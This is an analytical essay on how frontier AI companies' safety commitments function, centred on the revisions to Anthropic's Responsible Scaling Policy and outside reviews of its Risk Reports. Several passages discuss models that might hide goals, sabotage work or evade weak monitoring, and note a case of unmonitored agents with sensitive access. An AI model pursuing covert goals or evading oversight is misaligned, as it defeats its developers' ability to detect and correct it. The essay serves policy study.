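# How safety commitments work inside frontier AI companies, and how their role changes as the companies grow

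## What AI companies promise about safety, and what the promises are for

A few companies build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, called frontier models. These companies include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta (Llama) and xAI (Grok). All five have published documents accepting that such systems could cause severe harm, and have made promises about preventing it. A safety commitment is a public or internal statement in which a company binds itself, firmly or loosely, to a practice that should reduce harm from its AI.

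Most of these commitments were voluntary at first. They range from a sentence about benefiting humanity to a table of tests that a model has to pass before release. Some violations would be much easier to detect than others.

### Six kinds of commitment

A company's first promise is usually its founding mission. OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a non-profit research company with $1 billion in pledged donations and the goal of advancing AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", without any need to earn a financial return. It is hard to name a product launch that would plainly have violated the goal of benefiting humanity. The commitment on financial return was easier to check, and it held until 2019, when OpenAI set up a for-profit arm. Companies can also reword their missions. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI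 dropped the word "safely" from its mission when it restructured as a for-profit.

OpenAI's 2018 charter made a narrower promise about what it would do if another group came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. The charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If the other project was "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious", OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. This is a real if-then promise, and keeping it would require a large sacrifice. But OpenAI would judge both the rival's values and its odds, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements. According to *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026), the principles OpenAI issued in April 2026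 contain no such clause.

Companies also pledge resources. The best-known example is OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which launched a team to work out how humans could control AI much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", spread over four years. Because the pledge covered only computing power secured by July 2023, it would become a much smaller share of OpenAI's total if the company kept buying chips. The post is also ambiguous about who gets the computing power. One sentence assigns it to the new team's effort, and another to superintelligence alignment in general, which OpenAI expected many teams to work on. Within weeks, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN 14* overstated the promise by describing the team as "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute".

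Corporate structure can be a commitment too, because it settles in advance who gets to decide, even when it includes no promise about a particular model. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, describes a recent and elaborate example. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it has to weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' financial interests. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees with no financial stake, elects a majority of the board. The co-founders' holding company has 50.1% of the vote on most other matters.

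AI companies made safety pledges to governments in two rounds. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). They promised to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to report publicly on what their systems could and could not do. xAI, which launched that month, did not sign, but it joined fifteen other organisations in the second round, the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The Seoul signatories went further, agreeing to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below them.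 They also agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025.

### The frontier safety framework

Frameworks are the most detailed of the six kinds. A frontier safety framework is a public document in which a company explains how it will judge whether a model is dangerous and what it will then do. Anthropic published the first, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, lists twelve companies that had a framework by December 2025. Twenty companies had signed the Seoul commitments by then, so on METR's count at least eight of them had no framework ten months after the deadline.

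The core of a typical framework is a chain of if-then rules. OpenAI, for example, tests how much a model helps someone trying to make a biological weapon. If the model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, OpenAI rates its capability High and has to put adequate safeguards in place before release. If the model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, the rating is Critical, and OpenAI has to have the safeguards in place while the model is still in development. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes the general logic using two measurements, one of risk and one of control. When risk crosses its threshold, control has to reach a matching threshold, and if it cannot, the company should commit to pausing development or deployment until it can.

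METR found nine recurring parts in the twelve frameworks, and half of the companies had all nine.

| Part of the framework | What the company sets out | Frameworks with it, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards | 9 |
| Model weight security | Protection against theft of the model | 11 |
| Deployment mitigations | Measures against misuse of a model in use | 12 |
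| Conditions for halting deployment | When it will hold back a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | When it will stop building | 8 |
| Full capability elicitation | Tests that do not underestimate the model | 7 |
| Timing of evaluations | When and how often it will test | 9 |
| Accountability | Oversight from inside and outside the company | 12 |
| Updating | How it will revise the framework | 12 |

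In METR's count, every framework provided for its own revision, but only two-thirds contained conditions for halting development. The frameworks from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each had all nine parts METR looked for, while xAI's lacked a testing schedule, full capability elicitation and conditions for halting development. METR counted a part as present whether it was a firm rule or a loose aspiration.

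Frameworks have also begun to gain legal force. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company can show compliance by signing a code of practice that obliges it to give its framework to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Stelling and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, and say nobody yet knows what would count as a violation. The fine is trivial for firms of this size, but the law may still make them less willing to write precise commitments, which are easier to break than vague ones.

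### Three functions

Commitments can do three jobs for the company that makes them.

One purpose of these promises is to recruit and keep researchers. Those with rare skills can choose where to work, and many of them worry about what they are building. OpenAI appealed to them openly in its 2015 announcement, which described its goal and structure and then said, "We hope this is what matters most to the best in the field." The same worries can also lead people to leave. Dario Amodei and six colleagues left OpenAI to start Anthropic, where he is chief executive, partly because they thought OpenAI was putting too much weight on commercial products, according to a Fortune profile of Amodei.

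The stated purpose of safety commitments is to govern a company's decisions. A commitment does this when it changes what the company does, such as by delaying a release, adding a safeguard that would otherwise have been left out, or stopping a model from shipping at all. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI gave this as the reason for both its charter clause and the cap it then had on shareholders' returns. It reasoned that without a cap, it might have an incentive to chase unlimited value and risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous.

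Another purpose is reputation, meaning the trust of customers, investors, governments and the public. Amodei told Fortune that Anthropic had found "synergies" between its safety work and building models that would appeal to large businesses, which "value trust and reliability". Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly where their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. Because reputation affects recruitment, the two purposes are hard to separate.

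A single text can serve all three functions. *Introducing Superalignment* allocated a resource, reassured the public, and advertised jobs, closing with an appeal for machine learning experts to apply. Evidence that a promise helped with hiring doesn't show that it failed to govern the company, since people may have joined because they expected it to. The functions differ in timing. A company gets most of the hiring and reputation benefits soon after it makes the promise, but the burden of keeping it comes later, when a model is ready before its safeguards are.

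### Stages of growth

The balance among the three functions may change as a company grows, a process that can be divided into four stages. The company starts as a research group funded by donations or a patron. It then takes large investments from backers who mostly expect a return. Next, it releases a mass-market product. Finally, it goes through a restructuring or a public listing that opens ownership to ordinary investors.

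| Company | Research group | First large investments | Mass-market product | Restructuring or listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Non-profit, 2015 | Microsoft, $1 billion, 2019 | ChatGPT, 2022 | For-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, 2025; confidential filing for a listing, 2026 |
| Anthropic | Former OpenAI staff, 2020–21 | $580 million round, 2022; Amazon, up to $4 billion, 2023 | Claude, 2023 | Listed November 2026 |
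| Google DeepMind | DeepMind, London, 2010 | Google bought it, 2014 | Bard, 2023, later Gemini | Inside a listed company since 2014; merged with Google Brain, 2023 |
| Meta | Facebook AI Research, 2013 | Parent company's own revenue | Llama models and Meta AI assistant, 2023 | Parent listed in 2012 |
| xAI | Launched 2023 | $6 billion round, 2024 | Grok, 2023 | Merged with SpaceX, which listed in June 2026 |

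Frontier AI companies moved quickly toward the stock market in 2026. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, raised $75 billion in its June IPO, soon after merging with xAI, according to Ruwitch's *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (2026). The same month, AP (2026) reported that OpenAI had filed confidentially for an IPO. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after a sale that raised more than $81.3 billion and valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026).

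Only OpenAI and Anthropic started as independent research groups and went through the stages roughly in order, so most of the evidence about growth and commitments comes from these two companies, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Meta's AI researchers have worked inside a listed company from the start, and DeepMind's have since 2014. Both are useful comparisons, because if their commitments changed at the same time and in the same way as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, a company's own growth is probably not the cause. xAI went through all four stages in three years.

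The effect of growth is also hard to isolate, whichever cases are chosen, because over the same period these companies' models became far more capable, their rivals multiplied and governments started to write rules. A commitment that changed in 2025 was subject to all of these pressures.

### What the evidence can show

Company documents show exactly what a company promised and when, and anyone can compare versions. But they do not show what the company does internally, and their wording is often too vague to check against what it does. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, most of them drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" qualified the most important actions, including pausing, and this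 vagueness often left outsiders unable to tell whether a company had kept its commitments. A company with a low score is not necessarily careless, since it may do more than it has written down.

Documents also differ in the consequences of a false statement. A misleading blog post causes some embarrassment, but a misstatement in a prospectus carries legal liability, so Anthropic's description of its own voting structure is about as reliable as company documents get. The same liability encourages a company to list every danger it can think of. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic gave roughly 94 of some 300 pages to risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Those pages protect the company from lawsuits whether or not its managers worry about extinction.

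Staff accounts can reveal what company documents leave out. Half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received the computing power OpenAI had pledged in 2023. But people on one team know their own budget better than the company's, and the pledge was vague enough for OpenAI to count work done elsewhere in the company. Former staff are also not a random sample, since people who are content with how a company handles safety have less reason to resign over it or call a reporter. Current staff have salaries, shares and confidentiality agreements to consider, so both groups can give a lopsided picture even when they are truthful.

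Outside audits should correct for both, but how far they do depends on access. Stelling and colleagues worked from published frameworks, and they note as a limitation that documented commitments may not reflect actual practice. An auditor with inside access can compare a company's commitments with its internal records, but under a voluntary arrangement the company chooses the auditor, the material and the timing. A favourable finding then covers only what the auditor saw, while an unfavourable one is stronger evidence because the company could have steered the auditor away from the problem.

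There are three competing explanations for the companies' record. The first is that safety commitments are working rules, written early under great uncertainty and revised as the companies learn. On this view, Anthropic's rewrite of its RSP in February 2026 was maintenance. The second is that commitments mainly win staff, trust and legitimacy, and change little about the work inside the companies. The third is that the promises were sincere when made, but competition and the demands of growth have since weakened them.

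## The view that safety commitments are working rules revised with experience

The first explanation treats a safety commitment as a working rule. In 2023 nobody had experience managing catastrophic risk from AI, so the people who wrote the early frameworks had to guess which abilities would prove dangerous, how to test for them and which safeguards would be practical. Some of those guesses were going to be wrong. A company that kept a rule after noticing it was mistaken would waste its staff's time on the wrong precautions. Engineers and doctors routinely correct their rules in the open.

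If this view is right, a company should explain its changes and tie them to something it has learned. Some changes should tighten the rules, because a company should find gaps in its rules as well as excesses. Between revisions, the company should follow its existing rules even when they are inconvenient. Anthropic's RSP is the best case for checking these predictions because it is the oldest framework, Anthropic has kept every version public, and several of the people who wrote or revised it have argued about it openly.

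### The if-then rule, step by step

Anthropic (2023) built the first version around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. It placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2.

Under Anthropic's original threshold, a model counted as ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of a deliberate catastrophe compared with what search engines and textbooks already allowed. A catastrophe meant thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model also counted if it succeeded on half of a set of tasks that tested for early signs of an ability to copy itself and survive without human help.

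Anthropic would check for warning signs while a model was still in training. The threshold covered anything the model could do after further work costing less than 1% as much as its training, because extra tuning or better tools can bring out abilities that a quick test misses. Anthropic also wanted a buffer, so the tests were meant to flag a model while it was still a sixfold scale-up short of the threshold.

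A positive test called for two sets of safeguards. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to secure the weights well enough that criminals were unlikely to steal them and even a state could do so only at significant expense. Before Anthropic released the model, experts had to try hard to misuse it and fail. If the safeguards were late, Anthropic would "pause the scaling" of its models, delay their release, or both.

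People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on a rule like this. Someone who doubts that a chatbot will ever help build a bioweapon gives up nothing by promising to act if one does. The rule also gives engineers a deadline, because they have to finish the security work before the model is finished.

Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined and promised to define it before training an ASL-3 model. It compared the process to "building the airplane while flying it", so revision was part of the design from the start. Other passages sounded much firmer. Anthropic expected the ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints", and it wrote in a footnote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to do so. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a submission to the British government, described the company as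 "unilaterally adopting" the policy and called the pause commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

### Eight revisions in under three years

By July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4. Its changelog gives a reason for most of the changes.

| Version | Main changes | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Testing interval doubled to six months; fixed test recipes gave way to a general argument that a model is far enough from a threshold; new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Frequent testing crowded out better testing, and fixed methods went out of date |
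| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; no more promise to define the next level in advance | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Theft by a few insiders adds little to the risks that ASL-3 addresses |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Pause commitment dropped; Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap added | One developer cannot keep the whole industry's risk low |
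| 3.1, April 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated research; explicit freedom to pause anyway | Readers had found the wording ambiguous |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and approves the choice of reviewers | None in the changelog |
| 3.3, May 2026 | New wording of the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons | The old wording tracked the threat poorly |
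| 3.4, July 2026 | Research threshold changed again; full Risk Reports go to at least 200 staff instead of all with regular clearance; Anthropic must disclose when it redacts | The threshold was hard to put into practice, and a growing company needs tighter secrecy |

Version 2.0 fits the working-rules view best. In its public log of updates, Anthropic (2026) still lists the lapses it disclosed alongside that version. One round of tests finished three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as prompting it to reason in steps, and the tests in one area were not designed around the sixfold buffer. A company that cared only about appearances would have had little reason to disclose a three-day delay that no outsider could have noticed. Anthropic concluded from the lapses that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of its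 own compliance.

Version 2.2 is harder to judge. Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in the same month that it first put ASL-3 protections into effect. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat behind ASL-3 involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they are more likely to get one through a jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests that defeats a model's safeguards) than through theft by an employee. But it could have made this argument a year earlier, because the argument did not depend on recent experience. Perhaps Anthropic had learned that it could not meet the stricter reading in time. Changing a rule for that reason can be honest, but a company that does so often will always appear to comply with its own rules.

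Some revisions have strengthened oversight and public disclosure. Version 3.2 gave the Trust new powers over outside review, and version 3.4 added a duty to disclose redactions. But changes to what Anthropic must have in place before it trains or releases a model have mostly made the rules looser or less specific, although versions 2.0 and 2.1 added thresholds for dangers that version 1.0 had left out.

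### What the policy was for

Holden Karnofsky has made the fullest case for reading the RSP as a working rule. He helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on version 3.0. He lists three goals he originally had for such policies.

His main aim was to create a "forcing function", a public target that pushes people to finish difficult work. If a company has said that a model with a certain ability is unsafe without a certain safeguard, it will try hard to build the safeguard, if only to avoid embarrassment. He also hoped that companies would try out practices that governments could later require, and that the policies would bring people closer to agreement on the risks and how to address them.

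Karnofsky thought a few developers with a long lead might slow down somewhat, but his goals neither included nor depended on a substantial voluntary pause. METR's original proposal suggested an escape clause for a careful developer whose reckless rivals kept scaling. The developer could keep scaling too, provided it had exhausted the alternatives and told its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe.

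Karnofsky's best evidence that the forcing function worked is Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks. Researchers gave priority to Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for dangerous requests and answers, largely because the RSP required strong protection. Beyond the research, engineers had to fit the classifiers into live products and keep running costs low, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and companies that sell access to Claude on their own platforms had to run the same filters. Karnofsky thinks that without a declared company goal, only some teams would have made this a priority, leaving the protection weak. Later, when someone proposed loosening a filter, colleagues would often point out that Anthropic would have to explain the change in its next public report on the safeguards.

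Anthropic's activation of the ASL-3 protections in May 2025 is even stronger evidence that a commitment can govern a company's decisions. Anthropic activated them because it could no longer make a good case that its model's risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, Karnofsky said the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic had accepted a good deal of work and some annoyed customers because its own rule put the burden of proof on showing that the model was safe. Karnofsky is an employee defending his own project, but he also reports its failures and is unsure whether the jailbreak work deserved all the effort it received.

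Karnofsky is more doubtful about security. The RSP led to a company-wide push on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave Anthropic's network, which make it harder to steal something as large as a model's weights. He considers this a reasonable bet, but worries that it drew attention away from duller improvements that would have protected Anthropic against more kinds of attack.

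The hope of influencing law was partly fulfilled. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and parts of the EU's rules to company frameworks. Karnofsky concedes that no government has come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause. The EU's code of practice arguably goes further than he acknowledges, since companies that sign it agree to proceed only if they find the risk acceptable.

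### Why the higher levels failed

The forcing function worked only if people thought they could reach the target. Anthropic's staff generally took the RSP to mean that, at ASL-4 and above, the company had to protect its model weights against state-backed hackers. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years, and the research institute RAND had judged the highest level of security currently impossible. Karnofsky could not see a way to meet such a standard in time without pausing, potentially for years. He saw a choice between projects that were unlikely to succeed and would probably waste a lot of effort, and gradual improvements made in the hope that the deadline would not come soon.

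He also thought the rule was starting to corrupt the tests. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of these thresholds, it would have to stop or slow down, at great cost. He said this put "enormous" pressure on staff to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he says he felt the pressure.

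Events in February 2026 give this view some support. On 10 February Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to do the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to write a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of its models pursuing goals of their own. Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, as it had promised when it launched its previous model. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed both the threshold and the obligation.

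Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite since February 2025, so it was not a reaction to Opus 4.6, although the timing looks bad. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, recalls that staff could follow early discussions a month before Karnofsky began. A more serious difficulty for the working-rules view is that the pause commitment had never forced Anthropic to pause. The company had experience of preparing for ASL-4, but it gave up the commitment because of the disadvantages it expected from keeping it.

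### What replaced the pause commitment

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists safeguards for each dangerous ability in two columns, one for what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do and one for what it thinks the entire industry should do, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone.

Anthropic's own commitments sometimes differ greatly from what it recommends for the industry. For a model that could help an expert team create a weapon far deadlier than COVID-19, Anthropic promises to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and advise policymakers on them. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to get dangerous help from the model or steal it. Meeting that standard would probably require RAND's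 Security Level 4, which Williams and Freund describe as protection against theft by states. Earlier versions of the policy presented some of these recommendations as Anthropic's own commitments.

The Frontier Safety Roadmap takes over as the forcing function. It lists public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, and Anthropic grades its own progress on them. The goals are "not hard commitments", but Anthropic says it will try to avoid lowering them simply because it has failed to reach them. Karnofsky compares this to a runner who goes faster when aiming for a personal best than when aiming for the world record. By 2 April, Anthropic had met two goals: launching ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. Starting a project is an easy goal to meet, so this early success means little. Anthropic has since replaced the first goal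 with more detailed ones for the projects.

Anthropic now uses Risk Reports to inform people. Every three to six months it has to publish a report that assesses the overall danger from its models, including some used only internally, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If it concludes that industry-wide risk is high and decides to continue partly because rivals would continue anyway, it has to say so, and both the board and the Trust must approve the report.

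Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations: when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, and when every competitor with such a model can show strong evidence of safety but Anthropic cannot yet do as well. Anthropic admits it will often lack the knowledge about rivals needed to judge either condition. It remains free to pause in other cases, and has said so explicitly since April.

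### Kaplan's and Karnofsky's reasons

Anthropic's official reason is a collective action problem. If one careful company stops and the others do not, the least careful set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" and that it made no sense to bind Anthropic alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Kaplan denied that this was a U-turn, and said that if Anthropic's competitors were all openly doing the right thing about catastrophic risk, Anthropic would do as well or better.

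Karnofsky reaches the same conclusion for somewhat different reasons. He thinks Anthropic couldn't end the race by pausing as an example to others, because some companies close behind the leaders would treat the pause as an opportunity. He also doesn't expect a pause to alarm governments into acting. He expects the industry to spend a long time in what he calls a "grey zone", where a company can no longer show that its model is safe but can't yet convince others that it is dangerous. A company that stopped there would look alarmist, and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire.

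He does not rule out that stopping alone could be right in some future situation, but he objects to promising it in advance because he has very little confidence that anyone can write down the right conditions. He also says disappointment about regulation did not prompt the change, since that news was old by 2026. He regards version 3.0 mainly as fixing a faulty design.

The working-rules view depends on that last claim, which is only partly convincing. Companies did learn from experience that thresholds are hard to measure and that the people measuring them come under pressure, but they already knew about competition. METR's proposal discussed reckless rivals in 2023, and the first version of Anthropic's policy had a footnote about other companies' dangerous models. By 2026 Anthropic had changed its response to this problem. The change may have been right, but experience with the rules was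 not the only reason for it.

### Whether the RSP was a promise

Critics accept that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the RSP, but they complain that its employees had told people to rely on it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic staff told him on more than a dozen occasions that the RSP bound the company like Ulysses tied to the mast. Some said the company was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers. When someone complained online that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy.

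Hubinger has since said he meant only that the text made clear where the lines were, and that he never claimed Anthropic could not move them. That is a fair reading of his literal words, but a line that the company can move as it approaches does little to help someone decide whether to trust the company, which Habryka argues is what people were asking about. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression of a binding promise, but says he has seen few specific examples of people who made important decisions because of it. Thomas thinks the wording of version 1.0 and the statements of many employees, including his own, showed poor judgement and deserve criticism.

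Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, bases his argument about trust on this history. He agrees that Anthropic should not pause merely because an old document requires it, and he thanks the company for announcing the change before it had to break the rule. He still thinks it broke a promise. In his view, a company can be right to break a promise and should still face the anger of those who relied on it, because only that anger enforces a voluntary commitment. If Anthropic treats the anger as a further reason to avoid commitments, nothing will enforce the next one. He therefore wants Anthropic to stop using the word "commitment" and speak of its intentions instead.

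His case is strongest on the escape clause. The RSP was always conditional, as defenders of version 3.0 point out, but the conditions have changed a great deal. According to Williams and Freund, version 1.0 allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling recklessly towards imminent catastrophe. Version 2.0 allowed it if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Under version 3.0 Anthropic can cross the threshold first. It now starts from weaker safeguards and needs a reason to raise them, whereas before it needed a reason to lower strict ones. Mowshowitz has promised to publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for a long time at real sacrifice to itself.

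### GovAI's mixed verdict

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund gave their personal views in an assessment for the blog of GovAI, a research centre on AI policy. Their first reaction was rather negative, but it became more favourable as they studied the details. They mainly argue that Anthropic had three options. It could keep the pause commitment and honour it, which in its own view would mean falling behind and losing its influence on safety. It could keep the commitment and use the escape clause when the time came, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little to the danger even when they added a lot. The third option, which they prefer, was to drop the commitment, explain why and offer something else.

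This argument leaves out some options, though it is persuasive as a choice between an honest policy and a dishonest one. Williams and Freund themselves suggest that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing or spending for the Roadmap, or required its board to approve releasing models above a certain capability. Neither commitment would have forced Anthropic to stop while competitors carried on. Anthropic could also have kept the old rule until it needed the escape clause. Karnofsky considered this but thought it would leave staff with two incompatible plans, and that dropping the rule at the last moment would set a worse example.

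Williams and Freund worry that a company can now publish a report admitting unacceptable risk, release the model anyway and attract far less attention than if it had broken a promise to pause. They expect some other companies to cite Anthropic when they weaken their own frameworks, without adding similar reports. They also found that Version 3.0 no longer covers radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic did not explain the change, and they could only guess at the reason. One unexplained change does not refute the working-rules view, but the missing explanation is odd in a document meant to increase transparency.

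They most like the coverage of internal models, since a model can be dangerous before its release and no other frontier company reports on this in a structured way. They stress that Anthropic has kept every safeguard already in place. Their final judgement depends on how Anthropic carries out the new policy and how other companies respond.

### How the Risk Reports have held up

Anthropic ran a pilot before it introduced the new reports. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions was very low but "not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report with a review by METR. It then invited METR to examine part of the first full Risk Report, even though version 3.0 requires outside review only when a report covers highly capable models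 and leaves out important information.

Anthropic's February report argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, and METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the report. Both the original review and the update are public. Anthropic's old policy had not promised this kind of public outside review.

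The August report also contained some uncomfortable disclosures. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz lists training that exposed a model's private reasoning to pressure from grading, and a case in which unmonitored AI agents had access to sensitive resources. He was sceptical about Risk Reports at first but has since said he was wrong.

The thresholds remain a weak point. Anthropic has revised the one for automated research twice since February. Models now cross it if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the rate of AI progress doubles and the doubling is plausibly due to AI doing the research. If companies normally use three times as much computing power each year, and use it three times as efficiently, the yearly gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate would mean making two years' gains in one, or about 81-fold. Under version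 3.4, steady overall progress does not count as a doubling, even if AI is speeding research up while progress from other sources slows down. The models would then cross the threshold only if they could replace the whole research staff. Anthropic's reason is that it wants to detect a runaway acceleration, and steady progress is not one. The clarification may well be sensible, but it makes the test of faster progress harder to meet while AI is taking over more of the company's research.

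In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had much better access this time, but outsiders cannot check its conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, to keep it from helping other AI developers.

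The most revealing test concerned misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models probably lack strong covert abilities, that dangerous hidden goals are unlikely, and that Anthropic's monitoring and security would probably prevent a catastrophe if such goals existed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review and did neither, but they worked only from Anthropic's internal report.

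Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed. After they saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, its monitoring seemed weaker to them than it had from the published evidence.

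The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited gets weaker as models improve. The original RSP required Anthropic to have stronger safeguards ready when that argument failed, or to stop. Under version 3.0, unless one of the two conditions about competitors applies, Anthropic must instead describe the danger accurately and explain why it is going ahead.

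## The view that safety commitments mainly win staff, trust and legitimacy

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy mainly requires the company to explain itself to other people. The second explanation of the companies' record is that safety commitments were always mostly about reassuring the people a frontier company depends on. Many of these researchers, investors, customers and governments would hesitate to back a company that ignored the dangers of its own product. On this view, the commitments usually don't change the engineering much.

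The argument depends little on what leaders privately believe. A chief executive who is deeply worried about bioweapons and one who dismisses the risk face the same job applicants and regulators. Both do better with a published safety framework than without one, so the framework is poor evidence of whether a company's chief executive is worried.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) assumes, without testing it, that a good safety reputation probably helps a company attract talent and customers. Of the 80 papers it counted on safe AI development from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, 39% were about making better use of human feedback in training, which also makes chatbots more helpful. None were about controlling models that might work against their developers. This roughly fits the view that companies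 do safety research mainly when it is commercially useful. But another 24% were about how models work internally, which has a less obvious commercial use. Companies also do not publish all their research.

### Decoupling

The theory behind this view comes from two sociologists, Meyer and Rowan (1977), who drew many of their examples from schools and hospitals. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, they distinguished an organisation's formal structure, meaning its departments, policies and programmes, from its members' daily work. Most theorists assumed that formal structures exist to coordinate work. Meyer and Rowan argued that they also win legitimacy, which brings in money and support whether or not the structures make the work better. This was their explanation for why researchers kept finding organisations whose members broke the rules, ignored decisions and inspected one another's work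 only vaguely.

Safety is one of their examples. Once a society expects firms to take safety seriously, a firm needs safety rules and a safety department. It needs No Smoking signs even if nobody enforces them, because without them it looks negligent and the state may close its building. Similarly, employees, applicants, trustees and government agencies are more willing to trust, join or fund an organisation that follows the accepted hiring procedures.

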